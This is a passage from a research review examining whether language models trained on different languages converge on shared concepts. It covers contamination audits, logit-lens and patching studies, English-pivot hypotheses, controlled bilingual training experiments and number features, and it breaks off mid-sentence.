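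These small amounts seemed to affect how well models handled other languages. RoBERTa, an English model whose training text was 0.78% non-English, identified parts of speech better in languages it had seen more of, with rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. A language's similarity to English predicted performance less well. Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that no model trained on a very large corpus is truly monolingual. They did not retrain the models on cleaner text, so their evidence for the effect is correlational.

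Zhou and colleagues checked for stray English by running a language-identification program on 5,000 lines from each Goldfish corpus. In the eight main corpora other than English, the program labelled at most 0.1% of lines as English with high confidence. That would be about one megabyte of English in a one-gigabyte corpus, while even the smallest Goldfish models, which showed the weakest agreement, had five megabytes of text in their own language. Stray English therefore seems too rare to explain the main result. The Swahili corpus had more, at 1.5%, or about 15 megabytes.

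The audit says nothing about translated content, however. A French page translated word for word from English counts as French.

### Agreement between invented languages

Experiments with invented languages avoid contamination entirely. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, generated sentences in two artificial languages. Each sentence starts as one abstract symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with two more specific ones, which produces a sentence of 16 symbols. The two languages use the same rules in the early rounds but different rules and symbols in the later ones. A sentence and its translation come from the same choices in the early rounds, as sentences in two human languages might have the same meaning but different words.

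The researchers trained one model on each language. The two models' training data had no symbols in common, yet their representations of translated sentences were similar in the middle layers and less similar near the input and the output. The models were more alike when the two languages shared more rounds. In the Goldfish models, too, the search for translations worked best in the middle layers.

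Doshi and colleagues show that separately trained models can learn the same underlying structure from languages with different vocabularies. The world-structure explanation requires this to be possible, so the result removes one objection to it. But the artificial languages share rules that the researchers made up, and they don't describe a world. The structure underlying human languages could still come from the world or from what people everywhere find worth saying about it.

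### Original text, distant languages and old books

Researchers could improve the comparison by training each model only on text originally written in its language. They could find and delete sentences with close equivalents in other languages, then test whether the models agree less. As a control, they would need to train separate models after deleting a similar amount of untranslated text instead, since models trained on less text agree less anyway. Local newspapers and forums would probably be better sources than Wikipedia, although they would still cover some of the same events.

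Choosing languages whose speakers have had little contact with each other would help too, but such languages often have little original text online. Researchers could use older books instead, because some communities had little contact with each other when they wrote them.

Several groups have recently trained models from scratch on text from before a given date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares English models with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. The largest, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a classical Chinese model with 983 million parameters, trained on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840.

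These models were built to study history or to test forecasting methods, and there seems to be no published comparison of their internal representations. Comparing the Chinese model with an English one whose text ends in 1875 would be a demanding test of universal representations, because the two corpora would have no encyclopaedia or news agency in common and very little translated text. Researchers would still have to check each pair of corpora for shared sources and translations. For example, the Chinese corpus includes Buddhist scriptures, many of which are translations from Indian languages, so a model trained on old Sanskrit texts would be a poor choice for comparison with the Chinese one.

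Separating training data by period is much less useful within one language. People who wrote in English in 1930 had read books from 1840, and may have borrowed ideas, stories and turns of phrase from them. A present-day model's training data may include the old books themselves.

#### Checking the date of a corpus

Liu's account also shows how easily later text gets in. For a first version, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. The resulting corpus had little text from after 1644 but included some from the twentieth century. When listing emperors' reigns, the model continued past the one current in 1840 and named the next, which began in 1851.

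For the second version, Liu classified most of the books with a language model and deleted passages that mentioned later reigns, publishers or scholars. A search for other signs of late text still found at least four books probably written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. All the texts also have modern punctuation.

Liu then tested the model on histories compiled after 1840. Relative to a modern model, events after 1840 were about 38% harder for it to predict, character by character, than events up to 1820. Four modern models showed almost no such difference on the same measure. But none of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late text that the search of the corpus had found. A researcher who wants to rule out contact between two corpora therefore has to inspect the texts as well as the model's behaviour.

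#### Choosing test items for old models

Models of historical text also need different test sentences. Many FLORES sentences concern modern news and travel, so low agreement on them could just mean that neither model understood them. Sentences about animals, weather, family and farming, written in the spelling and punctuation of each model's training data, would be fairer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text did best at judging which answers fitted the period, but were much worse than commercial models at writing answers. Tests that use internal states or probabilities would therefore suit them better than tests of their writing.

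Even then, a low score would be difficult to interpret. The Goldfish results show that agreement falls when models have less text, and the work on word vectors shows that it also falls when corpora contain different kinds of writing. A model trained on Chinese poetry and court records might agree poorly with one trained on English novels and sermons for either reason. Comparing each of these models with a second one trained on different books from the same place and period would show how much agreement to expect from models of that size. If the Chinese and English models came close to that level, shared text would be an unlikely explanation for their agreement.

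## Testing whether a multilingual model's shared concepts are English ones

Claims about a common "language of thought" usually come from studies of a single multilingual model. Such a model might have one set of concepts that belongs to no particular language, or it might turn every input into something like English, work on that, and turn the result back into the user's language. Researchers call the second process using English as a pivot. In either case, a French sentence and its Chinese translation would produce similar internal states. The pivot is a serious possibility because many models are trained mostly on English text.

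The claim that a model "thinks in English" can mean simply that its internal states stand for English words. It can also mean that its concepts follow the distinctions made in English vocabulary. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, while English has one word for both. If a model's concepts were English in this second sense, it would treat the two Russian colours as shades of one colour even when processing Russian text. The tools researchers have used most are better at testing the first meaning.

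### Reading the middle layers as words

A language model processes text in layers, each of which adds something to a vector h for every token. After the last layer, the model takes the inner product of h with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. A difference of 1 between two logits makes one token e (about 2.7) times as probable as the other. The logit lens applies this final step to h from a middle layer, which gives the token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

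Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text. In one task, the prompt gave four words in French, German or Russian with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word in the same language, such as the French "fleur", for the model to translate. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so they could read off the probability of each. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither word stood out in the first 40. The English word was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70, although the task did not involve English, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten layers.

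Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works with concepts biased towards English rather than with English words, although the result looks like translation by way of English. They measured how closely each state lined up with the output vectors, on a scale where a typical output vector would score 100%. The states scored only about 20% until layer 70. Most of their content therefore lay in directions that hardly affect the next word, where the logit lens cannot detect it.

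A concept without a language could look English through the lens, as in this invented example. Suppose the first number in a vector measures how strongly it represents a flower, and the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese. The output vector is (2, 1) for the English word and (1, −1) for the Chinese one. The English word has the larger first number, perhaps because the model saw it far more often in training. A middle-layer state of (3, 0) represents a flower but neither language. Its scores are 6 for the English word and 3 for the Chinese one, so the lens makes the English word about 20 times as probable. If later layers change the state to (3, −3), the scores become 3 and 6, and the model answers in Chinese. Wendler and colleagues sketch an explanation along these lines.

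How a model divides words into tokens also affects the result. The English phase seemed weaker for languages whose words had their own tokens. All the Chinese test words had their own tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese version rose at least as early as that of the English one.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended the test to whole sentences. They had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how often the lens showed the English equivalent of a word before the model produced it. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23, the model trained on the most languages. In Llama 3.1 and Aya-23, this happened often for nouns and verbs but rarely for function words such as prepositions. Because they counted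 only English equivalents, the results do not show how often equivalents in a third language would have appeared.

### Steering with English

The logit lens only lets researchers observe a model, so Schut and colleagues also intervened on the model's internal states. They used steering vectors, which are differences between such states. For example, subtracting a model's state for "hate" from its state for "love" gives a vector, and adding a multiple of that vector to the model's states while it writes should make the text more loving. They made vectors for various topics from English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin sentences, then tested whether each vector could make the model use the target word in a sentence without making the text incoherent.

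English steering vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Schut and colleagues concluded that the models choose these words in English and that their concepts are not universal. But the models were trained on much more English than any other language, so the result could also mean that English sentences gave the most accurate estimate of a concept that all the languages share. Vectors for the same concept made from different languages were fairly similar, and part of the difference between them was due to the language itself.

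### Moving a concept between languages

Activation patching can separate a concept from the language that expresses it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave the 32-layer version of Llama 2 two translation prompts. The first asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the second asked for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the same position in the second, at one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts like these, the answer to the second prompt changed in two steps:

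| Layer of the patch | Usual answer to the second prompt | What the patch carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | Neither |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian | The output language |
| Later layers | "book" in Italian | The output language and the concept |

The model thus determined the output language before the concept. This suggested that the two were separate, but the model might still have had different concepts of a book for German and Spanish. To test this, Dumas and colleagues collected the model's states for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then replaced the state for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt with their average. If each state is the sum of a shared concept and a language part, averaging preserves the concept and blends only the language parts, but if the two are inseparable, the average should not represent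 the concept clearly.

The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability when given the average than when given a state from one language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement. The researchers found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Aya-23.

These results are good evidence against a separate concept for each language, but they are compatible with an English pivot. If the model turned all five words into its state for the English word "book", averaging the five nearly identical states would work just as well. The concepts were also simple, and most languages divide them up in similar ways. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test language-specific concepts such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", a feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods.

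### Shared grammar

Studying grammar partly avoids this problem, because other languages mark distinctions that English mostly lacks. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 3 8B and Aya-23 8B in 23 languages. For each combination of language and grammatical concept, such as number, tense or gender, they trained a classifier on states from the middle layer. They used a sparse autoencoder to split those states into features and estimated which 32 most influenced each classifier.

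For the same concept in different languages, the two lists shared up to 50% of their combined distinct features, or about 21 of the 32 in each list. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for grammatical gender. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so this feature is hard to explain as an English concept, although English does distinguish "he" from "she".

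Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features to test whether the classifiers relied on them. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the classifiers' average accuracy on Llama 3 to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%. In a further test, they changed a single feature while the model was translating. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, though for some concepts changing one feature was not enough.

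The overlap was similar in the two models, even though more than 90% of Llama 3's training text was English and Aya-23's developers designed it for 23 languages. Sharing concepts across languages therefore does not seem to require balanced training data. However, the researchers trained their autoencoders on mostly English text, which could favour features that English uses and miss those specific to other languages. They checked that the autoencoders could also reconstruct states from other languages, which only partly addresses this concern. They still expect the shared concepts to lean towards the way English handles them.

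### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing follows a chain of features from the prompt to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it produced Anthropic's finding that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness are active in several languages. The method has three steps:

1. Researchers train a substitute for parts of the model, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features that each read the model's state at one layer and help to reproduce the results of that layer and later ones.
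2. For a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
3. They discard the features and links that contribute little, which leaves a graph small enough to study.

The graph describes the substitute, which never reproduces the model perfectly, and it covers only one prompt at a time. People also name the features based on the text that activates them. A feature that responds to "large", "grand" and their Chinese counterpart would be labeled "largeness" whether its boundaries followed English, Chinese or neither. The Claude study is therefore strong evidence that the languages share machinery, but weak evidence about where the shared concepts came from.

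Models may share more across languages as they improve. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 20 open models, from the first Llama to Gemma 3, in English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili. They called a row or column of a model's parameters a neuron, and counted it as important for a language if deleting it noticeably changed the model's output for text in that language. Roughly 0.3% of neurons were important for all six languages. Within a model series, the ratio of these shared neurons to other language-related neurons rose from one generation to the next, as did performance on multilingual tests. Deleting the shared neurons also tended to do more damage in later generations.

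Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of abstract thought that does not depend on any language, but their measurements are not enough to show that. A neuron could be essential in every language because it does a routine job, such as tracking word order, and the neurons of an English pivot would also be essential in every language. Their formula also counts a neuron that five of the six languages need as "exclusive" to each of those five, so the contrast between shared and exclusive neurons is less sharp than the names suggest.

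### Whether the hub follows the dominant language

If the shared middle layers, or hub, lean towards English because English dominates the training text, a different mix of training languages should make them lean towards other languages. Trinley and colleagues applied the logit lens to three models on 54 translation tasks. Llama 3.1 showed mainly English in its middle layers. Aya-23 showed more languages, including Japanese when translating from English into Chinese, but English remained the strongest. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, a version of Llama 2 trained further on large amounts of Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers.

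The last result is the most informative because Wendler and colleagues had found the English phase in Llama 2. It suggests that the apparent pivot depends on a model's training data and can change with further training. But the developers also added 20,000 tokens to the vocabulary, which alone could make Chinese words easier to read through the lens. The paper's detailed example, translation from English into Chinese, is also a poor test of an English pivot because the input is already in English.

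Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the mix directly. They trained four small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text. A fifth model learned equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. All used a vocabulary built from equal amounts of the five languages. The researchers then scored how evenly each feature was active across languages:

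multilingual score = −Σ p(l) log p(l) / log 5

Here p(l) is the proportion of the passages activating the feature that are in language l. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, one equally active in only two scores 0.43, and one active in a single language scores 0.

In all four mixtures, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. A hub can therefore form without English or any dominant language. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that sharing is just hidden translation into English. Smaller models with four layers did not show the pattern. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size, but those models were also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text.

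The score measures how many languages use a feature, not which language shaped it. The 90% English model's hub could score as high as the balanced model's and still reflect English distinctions. Harrasse and colleagues do report that the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training data grew. By the paper's definition, however, a feature belongs to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language, so it could belong to two languages only if those passages were split exactly evenly between them. Overlaps as high as 77% should then be practically impossible, so the researchers probably calculated something other than what they describe.

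### English in written reasoning and in actions

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so one kind of pivot through English is visible without special tools. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics problems in Ukrainian, rewarding correct answers. The model's reasoning switched almost entirely to English, with Ukrainian falling to 0.3% of the words, while its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points to 71%. An added reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented the switch but reduced the accuracy gain. The same model kept reasoning in Chinese and Japanese when trained on problems in those languages, so models seem most likely to switch to English when their command of the other language is weak.

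In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) looked for a pivot in the behaviour of agents, models that work through tasks by calling tools. They gave eight models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and a choice of five tools, including one called Translate. The tools did nothing, because the study measured only which ones a model called and in what order. To account for variation between runs, they divided the agreement between two languages by the agreement between two runs in the same language. With randomness in the models' word choice turned off, this ratio was between 71% and 73% for four of the larger models. Even unrelated tasks often produced similar sequences of calls, and correcting for this lowered the ratios roughly fivefold.

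On tasks adapted from public tests, Translate was the most used tool, and the models wrote their reasoning almost entirely in the Latin alphabet even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil. The researchers then took Translate away. Agreement between languages appeared to rise, but only because the sequences became shorter, and short sequences match more easily. They therefore compared sequences of similar length:

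| Model | Non-English runs that began with Translate | Apparent change in agreement | Tests on which agreement fell at matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | +0.062 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | +0.055 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | +0.023 | 4 of 6 |
| Sarvam-M | 43% | +0.020 | 1 of 6 |

Removing translation lowered agreement on most tests in the three models that relied on it most. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, that these agents acted alike in different languages partly because they first translated the task into English. When the researchers pooled the tests, only Gemma 3's agreement fell under both ways of matching the lengths. The results were more orderly when the models were forced to translate first. Agreement rose on five of the six tests in Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, which had the most room to translate more, but on only three in Llama 4 and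 two in Qwen3.

Mukherjee and colleagues also told Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M to reason in the language of the task, but in languages with non-Latin scripts, the models did so in less than 1% of runs. The English tool names may have encouraged English reasoning. In any case, a model that writes its plans in English may still have concepts in its middle layers that aren't English.

### What sharing inside one model can show

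A single multilingual model has a limited number of parameters, and one feature for plural nouns takes up less room than 23 separate ones. It therefore has a reason to share concepts regardless of how the world is structured. The world-structure and shared-input explanations both predict this sharing, so finding it does little to favour either. Agreement between separate monolingual models is better evidence on this point because those models have no parameters in common.

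Suppose the two countries in the sheep example write in different languages, and one model is trained on both, with nine tenths of the text coming from the first country. If the model has one concept of a sheep for both languages, it will associate sheep with black at the pooled rate of 59%, although the rate in the second country's writing is 12%. Patching the concept from one language to the other would work perfectly, but the shared concept would mostly reflect the first country's writing and would be wrong about the sheep in both countries.

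Words that divide the world differently from English would make a better test than "book" or "small". Russian and Greek, for example, each have separate words for light and dark blue, so a researcher could have a model translate the Russian words into Greek. If the middle layers contained only the English word "blue", the model would mix the two up. Correct translations would show that those layers hold more than the English word, though the model could still treat both colours as kinds of blue. To find out whether English had shaped the concept, the researcher would need a comparison model that had learned less English or none. Bilingual training does seem to shift a model's English concepts, so such a comparison could reveal a difference.

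For some practical purposes, where the concepts came from matters less than whether languages share them. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to avoid toxic text in one language also works in others, as one would expect if the languages use the same features. The agent study is a reason not to rely too heavily on this, since a safety check written for the steps an agent takes in English may not fit the steps it takes in Hindi.

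## Training models that differ only in language

Two released models trained on different languages usually differ in other ways too, such as architecture, size and vocabulary. If they represent "wedding" differently, any of these differences could be the reason. Controlled-language training avoids this problem because the models are trained from scratch and differ only in the language, or mixture of languages, of their training data.

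Architecture and training method are easy to keep the same. The models should also share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because a word could otherwise be one token in one model and four in another. The researcher also needs a seed baseline, which is a comparison between models that differ only in their random seed.

The amount of text is harder to control. Adding French to an English model's training means either using less English text or training for longer, and either could change the model's English concepts. Topics are even harder to control, because French writers mention different food, politicians and sports than English writers do. A model that learns French from their writing therefore also learns about different things.

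### Adding a second language to English

*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tests whether training on a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. The study trained 40 language models of 310 million parameters each. It mainly compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and one other language: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and training method, and were trained on BabyBabelLM, a collection of text for or about children in many languages.

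The researchers matched the models first on the amount of English and then on the total amount of training. They made each comparison twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with different ones. Each training step covers about 33,000 tokens, so 1,500 steps cover about 49 million.

| What the two models have in common | English documents | Steps for the English-only model | Steps for the bilingual model | Median excess over the seed baseline |
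|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 1,500 | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 1,500 | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3,000 | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3,000 | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.32 |

To obtain the figures in the last column, the researchers first fitted a rotation between the two models on 3,000 common English words. They then compared where the models placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white–red, individualism–collectivism and rice–bread. Each contrast is a direction u, which points from the vector for one word to the vector for the other and has length one. A concept's position on the contrast is the inner product of its vector x with u. For each contrast, the disagreement between models A and B is

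D = average over all concepts of | x · u in model A − x · u in model B |

The excess is this disagreement minus the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds.

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages, four comparisons each). It was already present after 500 steps and was largest on average in the middle layers. It was almost absent from the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The excess remained when a more flexible map was used instead of a rotation.

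The effect is modest compared with the variation between seeds. English-only models that differed only in their seeds had an average disagreement of 2.26 after 1,500 steps and 3.20 after 3,000. With the same English documents, the median excess was about 7% of the seed baseline when the amount of English was equal, and about 17% when total training was equal. The 7% excess was also slightly smaller than the standard deviation among the seed comparisons (0.18). The consistent direction across eight languages is better evidence than any single comparison, but the comparisons reuse the English-only models, so one unusual model could raise the scores of several languages.

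Mukherjee and colleagues argue that neither unequal English nor unequal training explains the effect, since it remains when either is matched. However, the bilingual model's extra training could explain the effect when English is matched, and its smaller amount of English could explain it when total training is matched. A useful control would compare an English-only model trained for 1,500 steps with one trained for 3,000, to test whether another 1,500 steps of English move the concepts as much as 1,500 steps of French do.

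### Positions changed more than neighbours

Averaged over the 16 comparisons with the same English documents, the excess disagreement about positions along the contrasts was 0.386, about 14% of its seed baseline. For each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the excess was 0.015, about 2% of its seed baseline. The raw values have different units, so the percentages are the better comparison.

Concepts can move along a contrast without changing neighbours. Suppose an English-only model puts "snow" at 1, "wedding dress" at 2 and "rose" at 5 on the white–red contrast, while a bilingual model puts them at 1.4, 2.4 and 5.4. Each concept has moved by 0.4, so the distances between them are the same. This could happen if the second language mainly moved the vector for "red", which would change the direction of the contrast for every concept.

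Adding a language changed a concept's neighbours little more than changing the seed did, but it had a clearer effect on the concept's position relative to other named concepts. Whether the two models have "the same representation" therefore depends on which of these the phrase means.

The neighbour result is not good evidence of universality, though. On a scale where 0 means identical neighbours and 1 means none in common, two English-only models with different seeds scored 0.772, and an English-only and a bilingual model scored 0.787. Even the English-only models had mostly different neighbours, so adding a second language could not have reduced the overlap much. Some of the overlap may also be superficial. The items with the most stable neighbours included "extended mother", "extended father" and "extended son", which share a word, while "vegan" and "bamboo" were among the least stable.

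### Words for physical things

The 1,000 concepts cover subjects on which cultures differ, such as food, religion and family. As a negative control, Mukherjee and colleagues tested 100 common words for physical things, including parts of the body. The control words had an excess of 0.483 along the contrasts, compared with 0.386 for the cultural concepts. Their excess in neighbour disagreement was also larger, at 0.165. If the second language had changed only cultural concepts, the control words should have moved little.

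The paper concludes that learning a second language changes representations in general, not just those of cultural concepts. The main result therefore can't be explained only by cultural differences, such as a model that learned Chinese shifting its representation of "wedding dress" because Chinese brides often wear red. The conclusion also seems hard to reconcile with the world-structure explanation. People everywhere have hands and feet, so under that explanation the words for them should be among the most stable.

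However, most of the contrasts were cultural, even when applied to words that were not, such as "knee". Nothing about knees determines whether the word belongs nearer to duty or to freedom, so its position could easily vary. Physical contrasts such as heavy–light or hot–cold would test the world-structure explanation more fairly.

The study has other limits. The researchers trained each bilingual condition with only one seed, so they could not measure how much two English–French models would differ by seed alone. The models were small and were trained on at most about 98 million tokens. The researchers wrote the contrasts themselves and did not test whether the changes affect the text the models generate. The proportions of conversations, children's books, news and film subtitles varied from language to language, so the study did not hold topics fixed.

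### Relabelled copies of English

A researcher can keep the topics identical by creating the second language from the first. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, replaced every character in English Wikipedia with a different symbol. The result, which they called Fake-English, had the grammar, topics and word frequencies of English but shared no characters with it.

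"Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT" reports experiments with BERT models trained on pairs of languages. Each model learned in the first language to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and was then tested in the second. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Models tested in Spanish were right 72.3% of the time if they had learned the task in English, and 70.9% if they had learned it in Fake-English, which is English with its characters replaced so that it shares none with the other language. The difference was less than one percentage point for Hindi and Russian. Words and spellings common to two languages therefore contributed little to this transfer.

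Word order mattered more. When the researchers thoroughly shuffled the words within each sentence during training, accuracy after learning from Fake-English fell to 62.5% in Spanish and 43.1% in Hindi. When they replaced the Spanish or Hindi text with random words that kept the same overall word frequencies, accuracy fell almost to chance. Only the shuffled text preserved information about which words occur together, which fits the idea that models match languages partly through co-occurrence.

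In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) used a similar method to test the effect of shared content. They trained very small BERT models on an English New Testament and a relabelled copy that served as a second language, then scored how well the vectors for words and sentences matched those of their copies. The score averaged 0.70 over five seeds, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.25 when one language had only the first half of the text and the other had only the second. Some of this fall could be due to each language having less text, since the models also became worse at predicting words.

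Reversing the word order of every sentence in the copy lowered the score to 0.01, although the models predicted words nearly as well as before. Both languages still described the same events, so a mismatch between two languages inside one model can come from their form alone. The score compared the vectors directly, without fitting a rotation, so the model could still have arranged the two languages similarly in different parts of its vector space.

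*When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) points out that Dufter and Schütze used a corpus of only 228,000 words, about a thousandth of the text in its own experiments.

The balance between languages also affects how similar their representations are. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained models like GPT-2 on English and a relabelled clone of it. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of matching words, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average was 0.02 when the models were trained on equal amounts of the two languages, and 0.28 when they were trained on nine times as much of one as the other.

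A dominant language can thus cause a model to share more between languages, which is one way English-heavy training could produce apparently universal concepts. But dominance may not be necessary. When Schäfer and colleagues trained a model on ten clones in equal amounts, it predicted text in each about as well as a model trained on 1.7 times as much text in one language. Learning so many languages may have forced the model to reuse its parameters. Harrasse and colleagues likewise found that a model can form a multilingual hub without a dominant language. For English and French, the effect of imbalance was unclear.

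### Invented facts in two languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models of about two million parameters on invented facts written in two invented languages. There were thousands of facts, about where and when imaginary people were born and died. Each language was a set of sentence templates, with names, cities and years spelled the same in both. The researchers varied the share of facts that appeared in both languages from 0% to 30%.

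The models recalled almost every fact in the language in which they had learned it. Their accuracy in the other language ranged from about 40% to 100%. Models with high accuracy had similar internal states for the same fact in both languages, while the others grouped facts by language. The researchers measured this by dividing the similarity of each fact's states between languages by their similarity within one language. This score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

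Blum and colleagues identified two conditions that made models separate the languages:

- The language helped to predict the answer, as it would if Spanish texts mentioned Madrid more often than other texts did.
- The language was easy to recognise, for example because it had its own script.

They tested the first condition by adding new facts, each in only one language. When the additions made every city and year equally common in both languages, recall across languages improved, even if no fact appeared in both. When the additions increased the existing imbalance, recall worsened. They tested the second condition by having models read text one character at a time, which made the languages harder to tell apart and improved recall. Writing one language in capitals undid some of the improvement.

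All these models learned about the same invented world, but whether they shared representations between languages depended partly on how often particular cities and years appeared in each language's text. Text in real languages differs in the same way, partly because speakers live in different places and care about different things. A model might therefore represent the same festival separately in two languages because of differences in what people write about it.

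The templates had almost no grammar, and a model only had to recall one fact at a time. Like Dufter and Schütze's score, the similarity score compared states without fitting a rotation.

A much larger experiment suggests that models can learn shared representations without paired translations. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, about 80% English and 20% Finnish. Paired translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. By the end of training, the representations of English and Finnish sentences with the same meaning matched about equally well in all four models, and far better than in an untrained model or after shuffling. The pairs may have sped up the matching early in training, and they slightly reduced the number of language-specific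 neurons.

Common content may still matter. To keep the subject matter similar, every model took 5% of its text from the same collections of translations, whether or not the sentences appeared in pairs. The training text for the model with no pairs could therefore have included an English sentence in one place and its Finnish translation in another.

### Similar number features from different training data

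Models can also develop similar features from quite different training data. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. In many language models, these vectors contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A pattern that repeats every 10 numbers could distinguish numbers by their last digit.

The researchers found such patterns in every language model they examined, including models with very different architectures, and in older word vectors. They also found them in a list of how often each number appears in text, with no model involved. The patterns alone are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

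Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, changing the text in various ways. A stricter test was whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector. The table gives results for the transformer architecture only, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
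|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 77 |
| At most one number in each passage | 45 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

The repeating patterns were nearly the same in all five cases, so models with similar patterns can differ greatly in what a classifier can read from their vectors. The scores also show that the models learned about last digits from several sources, including the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Architecture mattered too, since the LSTM, an older type of network, had even stronger repeating patterns than the transformer but scored near zero on the classifier test.

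In another experiment, the researchers trained models only on addition problems with numbers of up to nine digits. A classifier could read the last digit from these models' vectors almost perfectly. They shared no training documents with the web-trained models, so the agreement between the two groups might look like good evidence for the world-structure explanation.

The two kinds of model still shared decimal notation and a tokenizer that splits long numbers into groups of three digits. To add these numbers, the model has to compute each group separately and carry anything above 999, so it works with remainders after division by 1,000. Since 1,000 is a product of 2s and 5s, patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers are useful. When every number in a problem fit in a single token, models did not reliably develop these patterns.

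Changing the number base changed the features that models learned from addition. Models trained in base 15 developed patterns of length 3, 5 and 15, and those trained in base 16 did not develop comparable ones. In web-trained models, divisibility by 5 was much easier to read from the vectors than divisibility by 3, although one is as much a mathematical fact as the other. These models' features reflect how people write numbers as well as the mathematics of numbers, so models trained on different data can still agree because of a human convention.

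### Separating language from culture

None of these experiments separates a language from the culture of the people who write in it. A two-by-two design would do so by training four models of the same kind on four corpora:

| | Content from English-speaking writers | Content from Chinese-speaking writers |
|---|---|---|
| **In English** | Original English text | Chinese text translated into English |
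| **In Chinese** | English text translated into Chinese | Original Chinese text |

Models in the same column learn the same content in different languages, so they differ only because of the language or the translation. Models in the same row learn different content in one language, so they differ mainly because of what the two groups of writers chose to say. "Culture" here includes everything that affects this choice, from local weather to censorship.

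If someone translated the first country's writing about sheep into the second country's language, black would still account for 61% of the colour mentions. A model trained on the original and another trained on the translation would agree almost perfectly about the colour of sheep, and both would be wrong. Agreement between models trained on different languages is therefore much less informative when the content is the same.

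With a seed baseline for each corpus, the possible results would have roughly these meanings:

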